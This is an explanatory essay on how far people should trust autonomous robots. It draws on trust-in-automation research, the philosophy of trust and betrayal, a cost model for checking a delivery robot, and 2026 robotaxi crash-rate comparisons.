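# How much people should trust autonomous robots, and how robots should calibrate their trust in people

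## What researchers mean by trust in a robot

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, selects an action in response and physically carries it out, without a person directing each step. Driverless taxis, warehouse carriers, hospital delivery carts and inspection drones all fit this description to different degrees. A delivery cart, for example, may steer itself down a corridor but still need someone to open the fire door. These robots are a type of automation, which Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". Automation also includes autopilots and the controllers that hold boilers at a set temperature.

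A welding arm in a car plant also moves and can injure people, but it repeats one programmed path behind a fence, and an engineer who has watched a few cycles can predict most of what it will do. A robot that travels among people meets situations its makers never tested. Software that only gives advice, such as a route planner or a program that suggests diagnoses, may deal with cases just as varied, but a person can reject the advice before acting on it. When a 200-kilogram delivery cart turns into a busy corridor, nobody can check the choice first, and a mistake can break someone's ankle. The distinction between robots and other automation is not sharp, because an autopilot also controls a moving machine and can kill people. Much of what researchers know about trust in robots comes from earlier work on aircraft, factories and control rooms.

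People who work beside an autonomous robot cannot read its software or foresee every situation it will meet. Lee and See argue that trust guides people in deciding whether to leave a task to automation when it is too complex to understand fully and no written procedure covers the case.

### An attitude or a willingness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, meaning a person or machine that acts on someone's behalf, "will help achieve an individual's goals in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Under this definition, the question of trust arises only when the outcome is uncertain and something the person cares about depends on it, which is not the case for someone looking at a robot vacuum cleaner in a shop window.

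The word "attitude" matters too, because earlier writers had used "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour alike. Lee and See separated these using the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein's scheme, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. A ward manager believes that a cart has arrived on time all month, feels confident in it, plans to send the blood samples with it and, if the cart is free, does so. Her trust is the confidence she feels, and her reliance is the act of leaving the job to the robot. A heavy workload, a shortage of time or confidence that she can carry the samples herself can keep her reliance from matching her trust.

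The main rival definition comes from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. In Lee and See's scheme, this willingness is an intention. Mayer and colleagues distinguish it from the act of trusting, because only the act exposes a person to risk. In their model, people act when their trust exceeds the perceived risk of the situation, meaning its stakes and dangers apart from their opinion of the trustee. A nurse may therefore let a robot cart carry clean sheets but not the only vial of a rare drug, even though she trusts the cart equally in both cases.

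Someone who thinks well of a robot but will not risk anything on it could count as trusting under Lee and See's definition but not, strictly, under Mayer and colleagues'. Lee and See's definition is more convenient for studying robots because it leaves the decision to rely on one to be explained separately.

Mayer and colleagues also found three reasons for trusting someone that recur in earlier work: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a domain. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. Each can be high while the others are low. For example, an honest and very able manager with no attachment to an employee may still use what the employee confides if that helps the company. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes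 people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but that doesn't make them more willing to bring it.

Ability is fairly easy to apply to robots, but integrity and benevolence are harder. Lee and See match the three grounds to performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). They concede that automation has no intentions, and so no loyalty or goodwill of its own, only the purposes its designers gave it. Asking whether a robot is benevolent therefore means asking whose interests it serves. A shop robot that guides customers to the most expensive brand, for example, may work faultlessly but serve the shop's interests rather than theirs.

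Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, instead translates benevolence as the robot's warmth and manner of communicating, and integrity as transparency and predictability. These qualities may well be what leads people to see goodwill in a machine, but a robot with a warm voice can serve any purpose, and Mayer and colleagues say explicitly that consistency is not enough for integrity, since a party can be consistently self-serving. Taken literally, their definition of trust covers only a party whom the person perceives as acting with volition, and philosophers disagree about whether an attitude towards a thing without a will counts as trust at all.

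### How trust, reliance and trustworthiness come apart

A person can rely on a robot without trusting it. For example, a nurse whose hospital has replaced its porters with a delivery robot may have once seen it stop in a doorway during an emergency, and expect it to do so again. She still loads the evening medicines into it every shift because no porter remains to carry them. Mayer and colleagues describe something similar among employees, who may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a manager would punish any betrayal or because they have no alternative. The nurse is worse off than an employee protected by such a manager. She is unwillingly vulnerable to the robot's failures, because her patients suffer if the medicines come late.

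A colleague on the floor below trusts the same robot but rarely relies on it, because the pharmacy is across the hall and walking there takes less time than loading the cart.

A robot's trustworthiness depends on how well it performs a given task under given conditions and on whose interests it serves, not on either of these attitudes. Suppose the robot made 995 of 1,000 daytime deliveries on time, but only 80 of 100 at night, when cleaners leave their trolleys in the corridors. If the nurse expects trouble on every daytime run, she undertrusts the robot, because her trust is lower than its trustworthiness warrants. If her colleague expects the night runs to go as smoothly as the day runs, he overtrusts it. Mayer and colleagues put the general point as a question, "trust them to do what?", and for robots one should also ask when and where. Trust that matches trustworthiness is called calibrated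 trust, and a person's trust can be calibrated to a machine as a whole but not to one of its functions.

Lee and See call too little trust "distrust". The later word "undertrust", which Kalluri uses, is better because a person can be right to distrust a bad robot.

These distinctions limit what researchers can conclude from usage logs or questionnaires alone. From a log of how often staff use the robot, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the nurse is its keenest supporter, and from a questionnaire, that her colleague is its heaviest user. Mayer and colleagues therefore call for a survey to measure the willingness and observation of behaviour to measure the risk people take. Trust can also be high when performance is low. In Kalluri's computer simulation of teams of people and robots, the scenario with an unreliable robot had the highest trust score (73.2) and the lowest rate of task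 success (33.4 per cent), while the most productive scenario had the lowest trust score (38.2). The simulated people followed rules that Kalluri had written, so these results show that such a mismatch can occur in a model but are little evidence of how often it occurs on a ward.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for what people do with automation, as opposed to how they regard it. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. The nurse's loading of the cart hardly counts as use, since nobody gave her the choice. *Misuse* is overreliance, as when people fail to monitor the machine or let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that could have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who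 work with it.

Lee and See give cases of misuse and disuse from before the age of mobile robots. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

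Disuse often begins with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs. As an invented example, suppose a delivery cart checks its path 100,000 times and a person is in the way 100 times. Its detector is good by the usual standards, catching 99 per cent of the people and raising a false alarm on only 1 per cent of the empty checks. The cart then stops 99 times for a person and 999 times for nothing, so about 9 per cent of its emergency stops are real. Staff who have to restart it eleven times for each person it detects will look for a way to switch the detector off.

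People can misuse a robot without overtrusting it. A hurried nurse who thinks poorly of the robot may still skip the check on its load. If a hospital dismisses its porters without asking what happens when the cart stalls at night, the hospital is at fault. Parasuraman and Riley note that this kind of abuse can promote both misuse and disuse among operators, which is a reason not to treat every failure of reliance as the user's error of judgment.

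### From control rooms to robots

Researchers first studied people's trust in machines closely among the operators of industrial plants. Lee and See credit Sheridan with proposing, in the 1970s and 1980s, that trust might govern people's relations with automation as it does their relations with each other. Muir tested the idea in the laboratory in the late 1980s, and Lee and Moray followed in the early 1990s, using simplified plant simulations that let volunteers run a process by hand or leave it to the automatic controller.

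Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, reported two such experiments. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed to them. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component but not to a separate component. Drawing on research on close relationships, Muir had predicted that trust would begin with predictability, move on to dependability and end in faith. The experiments showed the reverse, with faith mattering early and predictability coming last. Lee and See attribute this to the written description of the automation's purpose, which gave operators a basis for faith before they had seen it work. People who learn about a robot from its maker's publicity before they meet it are in a similar position.

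*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Earlier studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Taking over is also difficult, because manual skill decays without practice and the operator lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator called in by an alarm does not have that time. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault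 is beyond control.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take "irony" in Bainbridge's sense to mean a solution that makes a problem bigger, and they apply this criticism to human factors engineering itself, which relies on training, procedures, design and more automation. Bainbridge's argument draws on process industries and flight decks, not on experiments with robots, but it fits a remote supervisor whose delivery robots call for help only at the junctions they cannot handle. It also complicates the idea that good performance makes reliance safe, because as a robot's record improves, trust in it becomes better founded but the person who must step in becomes less ready to do so.

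Kalluri observes that operators of older automation supervised machines from a distance, whereas people who work with robots interact with them continuously, and each side has to adapt to the other. This raises the possibility that robots could also trust people. Mayer and colleagues' model covers only the truster's trust in the trustee, and Lee and See thought in 2004 that trust between people and machines did not run both ways. Two people who depend on each other are each aware of the other's trust and behave accordingly. Lee and See cite an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Participants handed over the pump more readily when they thought that others saw them as untrustworthy,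 but only if they believed that a person was taking it.

Some robots now have a partial substitute for that awareness. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers, selected from an initial 1,916 published between 2013 and 2023, that built a mathematical model of trust for a robot or similar agent and tested it in an experiment. Some of these models estimate how far a person trusts the robot. Others produce artificial trust, the paper's term for the robot's own estimate of how far it can count on the person. In the paper's example, a robot helping to lay a table learns that its partner often drops dishes, so it offers to carry the dishes itself and suggests that the partner bring the cutlery. To do this, the robot needs an estimate of how reliably its partner handles dishes, but it doesn't need to feel anything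 about the partner. Like a person's trust in a robot, that estimate can be too high or too low.

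## Whether a robot can be trusted or only relied on

Under Lee and See's definition, people can trust machines. Many philosophers object that people only rely on machines, and can trust only other people or groups of people, such as firms. The dispute is partly about the word "trust", but the answer also affects whom someone can reasonably blame when a robot fails, what a robot's apology is worth, and whether benevolence, one of Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust, can be a reason to trust a robot.

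The argument against trust in robots runs as follows:

1. A person who trusts is open to betrayal, whereas a person who merely relies is open only to disappointment.
2. Only something that can respond to the fact that a person is counting on it can betray that person.
3. Robots cannot respond in this way.
4. People can therefore rely on robots but cannot trust them.

People talk of trusting a car to start, which seems to contradict the conclusion. According to *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023), defenders of the argument say that the speaker is either using a metaphor or crediting the car with capacities it lacks.

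### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) illustrates the contrast between trust and reliance with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because he had promised them nothing. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives a similar case, in which a teacher leaves for class when a colleague passes the door at five to twelve. The teacher has no complaint if the colleague fails to appear one day, but would have one if the colleague had promised to knock.

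Baier holds that we trust people when we rely on their good will, and merely rely on them when we count on their habits, their fear of punishment or their wish for profit. For example, customers who learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop may keep buying there because they have no other shop and expect the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. These customers no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but still rely on them to be afraid of the guards.

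The premise about betrayal is too strong. A friend who forgets to collect someone from the station has let them down, but few people would call that betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and that most later writers dropped "let down". Restoring it makes the premise more plausible, but doesn't obviously help the case that robots can be trusted. Kant's neighbours, who relied on his regular walks to tell the time, would not have been let down either if he had missed one.

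Good will has also proved too narrow a condition for trust. Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor purely for the doctor's professionalism. Later philosophers therefore proposed other conditions. Karen Jones argues that trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to do what that person expects. The premise about responding comes from her account, but it should require only that the trusted party be able to respond this way, since Baier allows that people can trust someone who doesn't know they are being trusted. Katherine Hawley holds that trusting people means taking them to have made a commitment and relying on them to meet it. On any of these accounts, a robot would need a motive or commitment of its own to be trusted.

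### Why robots might be unable to betray anyone

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the argument to artificial intelligence, including the kind that controls robots. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group, which had proposed that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. He grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. These conditions are enough for trust on what he calls the rational account, in which trust is a prediction and motives don't matter. But he thinks this account describes only reliance. It implies, for example, that women can trust a sexist employer who treats them well only because he fears legal sanctions.

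The other accounts that Ryan considers require more of the trusted party. On the affective account, the trusted party must be moved by someone counting on them. Ryan argues that an AI system can't be moved this way because nothing matters to it. On the normative account, the trusted party must be able to understand an obligation and bear responsibility for breaking it. Ryan denies that AI can do this either. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about systems that inform medical decisions.

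Ryan tests his view on a case from Herman Tavani, who imagines a future car driven by a humanlike robot called Johnny-Bot. Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital and tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses because its task is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's programming left it no alternative. This reason is weaker than it looks, since many philosophers hold people responsible for their choices even if prior causes determine those choices too. Ryan's other point, that nothing matters to the machine, distinguishes Johnny-Bot from a human chauffeur more clearly.

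Sociologists have reached a similar view by different reasoning. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue that a robot can disappoint people but cannot, strictly speaking, betray them. They add that trust between people creates obligations on both sides, whereas it would be absurd for someone to tell a robot to treat them as they deserve. However, they define betrayal as involving both self-interest and an intention to harm, which is stricter than ordinary usage. In one of Ryan's examples, a friend blurts out a secret while drunk. The friend means no harm and gains nothing, but Ryan would still feel betrayed.

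The premise that robots cannot respond to being counted on is a claim only about present machines. Jones wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*), which leaves room for an artificial agent with a will. Some robots already estimate how much a person trusts them and act accordingly, so in a thin sense they respond to being counted on. Whether they treat it as a reason, as Jones requires, depends on whether having a reason requires caring about something or only behaving in the right way. Ryan takes the more demanding view, that it requires caring, but restricts his argument to AI built for limited tasks. His objection would still apply to a more general machine if it felt nothing and could not answer for what it did.

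### Trusting a tool by no longer questioning it

Nguyen rejects the assumption that people can trust only agents. He describes a form of trust in which people rely on something without questioning whether it is reliable. Climbers trust a rope in this sense when they stop wondering whether it will hold. Walkers usually trust the ground, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes they test each step, still relying on the ground but no longer trusting it.

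Nguyen also finds something like betrayal in these cases. Someone who is testing the ground is glumly disappointed when it gives way, but someone who is thinking of other things is shocked. He compares this reaction to people's feeling that their own shaking hands or failing memory have betrayed them. He argues that when people stop questioning a tool, they make it part of how they think and act, so its failure feels like a failure of part of themselves.

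Viehoff notes that Nguyen's account reverses the standard verdict on Kant's neighbours. If they had stopped thinking about whether he would appear, they would have trusted him in Nguyen's sense, even if they didn't attribute good will to him. Some philosophers also describe people who trust someone while still checking on them, and Nguyen's unquestioning attitude seems to exclude these cases. Nguyen presents his account as describing one form of trust among others, but Viehoff thinks the accounts compete because they classify the same cases differently.

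Nguyen does not claim that a rope deserves moral criticism, so his reply does not refute the argument if "betrayal" means a wrong that someone can complain of. But it shows that people's dealings with tools involve more than the word "reliance" suggests. This matters for safety because a nurse who watches a delivery cart at every corner may catch its mistakes, while one who has stopped thinking about it will not, whether or not the cart can betray her. Lee and See's broader sense of trust remains useful for the same reason.

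### Treating robots as social partners

Another reply, which Ryan discusses, comes from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. He proposes that people may have "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust" in a robot that appears to them as a social other, even if it lacks the capacities that trust between people normally requires. On this view, such trust depends on the relation that develops between person and robot rather than on the robot's inner workings.

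Ryan calls this misplaced trust and objects that it can deceive people about what machines can do. Sweeney (2023) accepts that people can take an attitude of trust towards social robots, but argues that this trust must be based on an independent judgement of how reliable the product is. This seems right, because a robot's friendliness is no evidence that it can carry a pan of boiling water, even though Coeckelbergh's account may describe how people come to trust a friendly robot.

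Psychological evidence shows that people sometimes judge robots in moral terms. Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle developed a questionnaire that covers sincerity and ethics as well as reliability and capability. But *The Social Triad Model* (Cameron, Collins and colleagues, 2023) reports that some participants answered "does not apply" to the more social items, especially when the robot neither looked human nor spoke. They explained that the robot had no agency or was serving somebody else. The moral ratings are therefore evidence of how people see particular robots, not of whether robots are sincere.

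People's reactions to a robot's failures also resemble their reactions when another person breaks their trust, according to studies that Wacquez and colleagues cite. They caution that much of this research uses tightly scripted scenarios, often shown as online videos. Even if people react just as strongly in real homes and workplaces, feeling betrayed doesn't establish that the robot wronged anyone.

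### The people behind the robot

People who trust a robot may really be trusting whoever it serves, as the participants who said that the robot was serving somebody else implied. Cameron and colleagues propose a "social triad" of user, robot and deployer, where the deployer is whoever the user sees as responsible for the robot, such as an employer, a researcher or a company. They draw on Clark and Fischer's idea that people see a social robot much as they see a ventriloquist's dummy, as a character with an often unseen authority behind it.

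Their evidence includes three attempts to run the same experiment, in which participants guided a robot arm to collect bolts from narrow tubes. University staff and students saw little risk and raised few concerns. At a manufacturing firm without a union, workers feared that their employer would use poor scores to decide whom to make redundant. They were willing to take part after the researchers held workshops with them and promised to give the firm only aggregate results. At an aerospace company already in dispute with its union over automation, the experiment never began.

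The robot and the task were the same at each site, so the workers' objections had more to do with management than with the robot. However, the sites differed in many ways, and the aerospace workers never used the robot. These cases show that distrust of a deployer can stop people from working with a robot, but they don't show how much of people's trust in a robot is trust in its deployer.

In a separate workshop, eleven participants built LEGO models of robots that provide care. Several imagined a robot that would keep secrets better than a person. When the researchers asked them to reverse the tone of their stories, one participant realised that a manager might exploit what the robot had learned about staff.

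The argument against trusting robots still allows people to trust the organisations that deploy them. Jones attributes wills to firms and government bodies, and Ryan accepts that people can trust the organisations behind AI. But people who trust a robot's maker still need to judge the robot itself. Nguyen points out that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know that rope's history, not whether its manufacturer meant well. Likewise, a robot's gripper may have worn out even though an honest company built it.

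Philip Nickel's account, which Viehoff summarises, combines the two. People trust a system when they give it discretion over something they value and expect it to serve its purpose, but they blame its designer if it fails.

### A home robot with a remote operator

A company might sell a humanoid robot for the home that loads the dishwasher and folds laundry by itself. When the robot cannot manage a task, a worker in another city sees through its cameras and moves its arms. The owner may be unable to tell from the robot's movements whether the worker is connected.

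If the robot drops a glass while working alone, its owner has reason to be disappointed in it, and to complain to the company if the company knew that the grip was weak. If a worker who has taken over the robot reads a letter on the kitchen table, the owner has reason to feel betrayed, because the worker knew she was counting on them not to pry. If the company secretly keeps the video, it has betrayed her too. Good intentions would not always excuse the worker. Baier observes that a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple, even out of kindness, has acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody left that decision to the babysitter. A worker who takes over the robot to load the dishwasher and then sorts the owner's medicines has overstepped in the same way.

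The case also complicates the social triad, because the worker is neither the robot nor the company and can betray both the company and the owner. The unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes carries a different risk here, because an owner who has stopped noticing the robot may undress in front of it without considering that a stranger might be watching. To work out whom she is trusting, she needs to know when a person is connected, who employs them and what the company records.

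### Blame, apology and benevolence

Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy lets companies shift blame onto their products. He argues that if a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, the manufacturer cannot use the car's autonomy as an excuse. Ordinary people seem to partly agree. In research that Cameron and colleagues cite, participants blamed a robot more than a person for the same error. When they could also blame others, they shifted blame from the robot to its owner, but did not shift it from the person to a manager.

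Viehoff sees a drawback to the view that machines can only be relied on. If it makes no sense to trust a machine, then it makes no sense to distrust one, and people lose a useful way of objecting to it. Calling the machine unreliable is not always an adequate substitute, because a robot that serves a shop at its customers' expense may be reliable. Those customers can still say they distrust the shop, as long as they know whose robot it is.

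An apology acknowledges a wrong and usually commits the speaker to doing better. If the argument is sound, a robot that says "sorry" does neither on its own behalf, though hearing the word may still change how people feel about the robot. When a company has the robot report its mistake and then pays for the damage, the company is the one apologizing.

Benevolence works in much the same way. Cameron and colleagues warn that a robot's simulated benevolence can mask its deployer's intentions. Better evidence of good will is whether the company profits from the owner's data and whether it warns her about faults she would not have discovered herself. Such evidence can give her a reason to trust the company, but even a well-meaning company can sell her an unreliable robot.

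## When relying on a robot is the better choice

A nurse who needs a drug from the pharmacy can send a delivery robot without checking what it brings, send it and check, or fetch the drug herself. Her trust in the robot will influence what she does, but the best choice depends on how often the robot makes mistakes, how much harm a mistake does, and how well she can catch one.

### When a check is worth making

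Let *p* be the robot's error rate and *H* the average harm of an error. If the nurse hands out whatever the robot brings, her expected loss is *pH* per trip. Checking each delivery adds a loss of *c* per trip but catches a share *d* of the errors, so her expected loss becomes *c* + (1 − *d*)*pH*. Checking prevents harm worth *dpH*, so it is worthwhile when *dpH* is greater than *c*, which means the error rate exceeds *c*/(*dH*).

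Suppose the robot brings the wrong medicine on 2 per cent of trips. A check takes the nurse one minute, and she catches nine errors in ten. An average error does as much harm as losing 100 minutes of her time. Without checks, the expected loss is 2 minutes per trip (0.02 × 100). With checks, it is 1.2 minutes: 1 for the check and 0.2 for the errors she misses. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 1/(0.9 × 100), or about 1.1 per cent, so this robot is worth checking, but one with an error rate of 0.5 per cent would not be.

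These figures assume that the nurse stays alert. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot watch an uneventful display for long, and a nurse who finds one wrong box in fifty may likewise start to glance at the labels instead of reading them. If she then catches only 40 per cent of the errors, her expected loss is 2.2 minutes, which is worse than not checking at all. At this error rate, a one-minute check is worthwhile only if it catches more than half of the errors. She may not realise that she is catching fewer, since she never sees the errors she misses. Drivers who supervise partly automated cars have the same problem.

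She could stop checking, but changing the check may be better. Suppose a barcode scan takes 12 seconds and catches 95 per cent of the errors, however bored she is. Her expected loss falls to 0.3 minutes, and scanning would be worthwhile even for a robot that erred on only one trip in 400.

Fetching the drug herself takes longer but may lead to fewer errors. Suppose it takes her three minutes and she picks up the wrong box once in 1,000 trips. The table compares her expected losses, in minutes per trip, for an ordinary medicine and for a dangerous one, where each error does as much harm as losing 10,000 minutes.

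| | Ordinary medicine | Dangerous medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 2 | 200 |
| Robot with an alert check | 1.2 | 21 |
| Robot with a careless check | 2.2 | 121 |
| Nurse fetches it | 3.1 | 13 |

The nurse should rely on the robot for one medicine but not the other, even though its error rate is the same for both. With these numbers, she should fetch the drug herself once an error would do more harm than losing 2,000 minutes.

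The rule simplifies a real ward. The robot has to make a second trip even when she catches an error, so the *H* in the threshold should be the harm of an error minus the burden of correcting it. The rule also requires her to measure her own time and a patient's suffering on one scale. Hospitals do this implicitly whenever they decide how many nurses to employ, though it may seem cold.

### How many flawless runs are enough

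To use the rule, the nurse needs to know the robot's error rate, and a record with no errors only puts an upper limit on it. If the robot errs with probability *p* on each trip, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trips without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5 per cent, and it is smaller when *p* is higher. So after *n* trips without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

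After 100 flawless trips, the error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, well above the threshold of 1.1 per cent. A robot that errs on 2 per cent of trips has about a 13 per cent chance of completing 100 without an error. The nurse would need about 270 flawless trips to show that the rate was below the threshold, or about 430 trips if one had an error.

These numbers also hold only if somebody notices every error. If the nurse's careless check catches only 40 per cent of them, she could find nothing wrong in 100 trips even if the robot's error rate were 7.5 per cent. A robot that nobody checks can have a perfect record however badly it performs, which is a reason to check a new robot carefully even if the errors caught at first don't justify the effort.

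The figure of 3 per cent is an upper limit. Someone who only wants the lowest expected loss needs a best guess instead. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, gives 1 in 102 after 100 flawless trips. That is just below the threshold, so by this standard she could stop checking. The choice of standard matters much more when an error can kill than it does for ordinary medicines, where at an error rate of 1 per cent she loses on average 1.1 minutes with the check and 1 minute without it.

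Meeting the stricter standard can take years of testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the formula behind the rule of three to driverless cars. In 2013, traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

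That calculation assumes perfect performance. If driverless cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20 per cent. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, researchers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take only 161 million miles.

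Safer cars have fewer failures to count, which makes their safety harder to measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving before selling them. They recommended adding simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence accumulates. They also noted that the benchmark set by human drivers changes, since the US death rate had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

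### Robotaxi crash rates in 2026

Robotaxis have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers, but not their death rates. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that by June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

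Waymo takes the crash rate for human drivers from police reports in the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because a federal study estimates that 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. The company has an interest in the result, but its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and it publishes the data needed to repeat the analysis.

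Waymo's mileage doesn't show that its cars kill fewer people. It is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths at all, and their benchmark includes freeways, heavy lorries and motorcycles. Waymo says it has driven too little to compare deaths separately.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint with an outside comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It covers crashes between 2021 and 2024, when companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes in their final sample.

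By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06. Its cars ran into the car in front at a rate 91 per cent lower than human drivers did. Because no law requires companies to report their mileage, Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage figures.

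### Disputes over the comparison

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The comparison sets 50 million autonomous miles against 222 billion human miles, but as Waymo points out, its precision depends mainly on the smaller fleet, and 64 crashes are enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the reduction in crashes. Allowing only for random variation, the true reduction is probably between about 60 and 76 per cent.

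Estimates for single cities can be unreliable because they are based on few crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates that are below the human rate by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but 4 per cent above it in Austin. The Austin figure covers only about 555,000 miles, in which people driving at the overall human crash rate would have had about two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

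A more serious worry is that the companies write the crash reports themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify reports from every US company that files them, including those that publish no mileage. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Based on the companies' written descriptions, the model classified only 7 of those crashes the same way. In at least 46 per cent of the reports that named a police agency in one field, the written description did not mention the police.

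Teoh and colleagues also relied on these descriptions, so they may have left out crashes that a human driver would have reported. But the difference between Waymo and human drivers would disappear only if they had missed more than two thirds of such crashes. Jang's own results for driverless cars mostly agree with theirs. In rear-end crashes serious enough to compare, automated cars were much less likely than human-driven ones to have hit the vehicle in front.

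Jang also found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes happened with nobody in the car. An empty car has no occupants to hurt, which makes the average driverless crash look milder. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless ones and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones, but the driverless figure was 44 per cent when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap in injury rates.

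Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag inflates have also fallen by 82 per cent. This is good evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes, and a city also benefits from empty cars because they have no occupants to injure. But that second benefit doesn't apply to someone deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi, because the car won't be empty.

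The benchmark also matters to a passenger because, as Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A passenger cannot usefully check a robotaxi's driving, so she must either leave the driving to it or travel with a human driver, perhaps herself. If she is sober and attentive, she should compare the robotaxi with her own record. Even so, she would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo's rate in the IIHS comparison. Nobody knows how many drivers manage this, because there are no public data on how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

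Older cars probably explain little of the average driver's disadvantage. In a study that Waymo cites, the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with the company to compare insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before insurers price automated miles differently.

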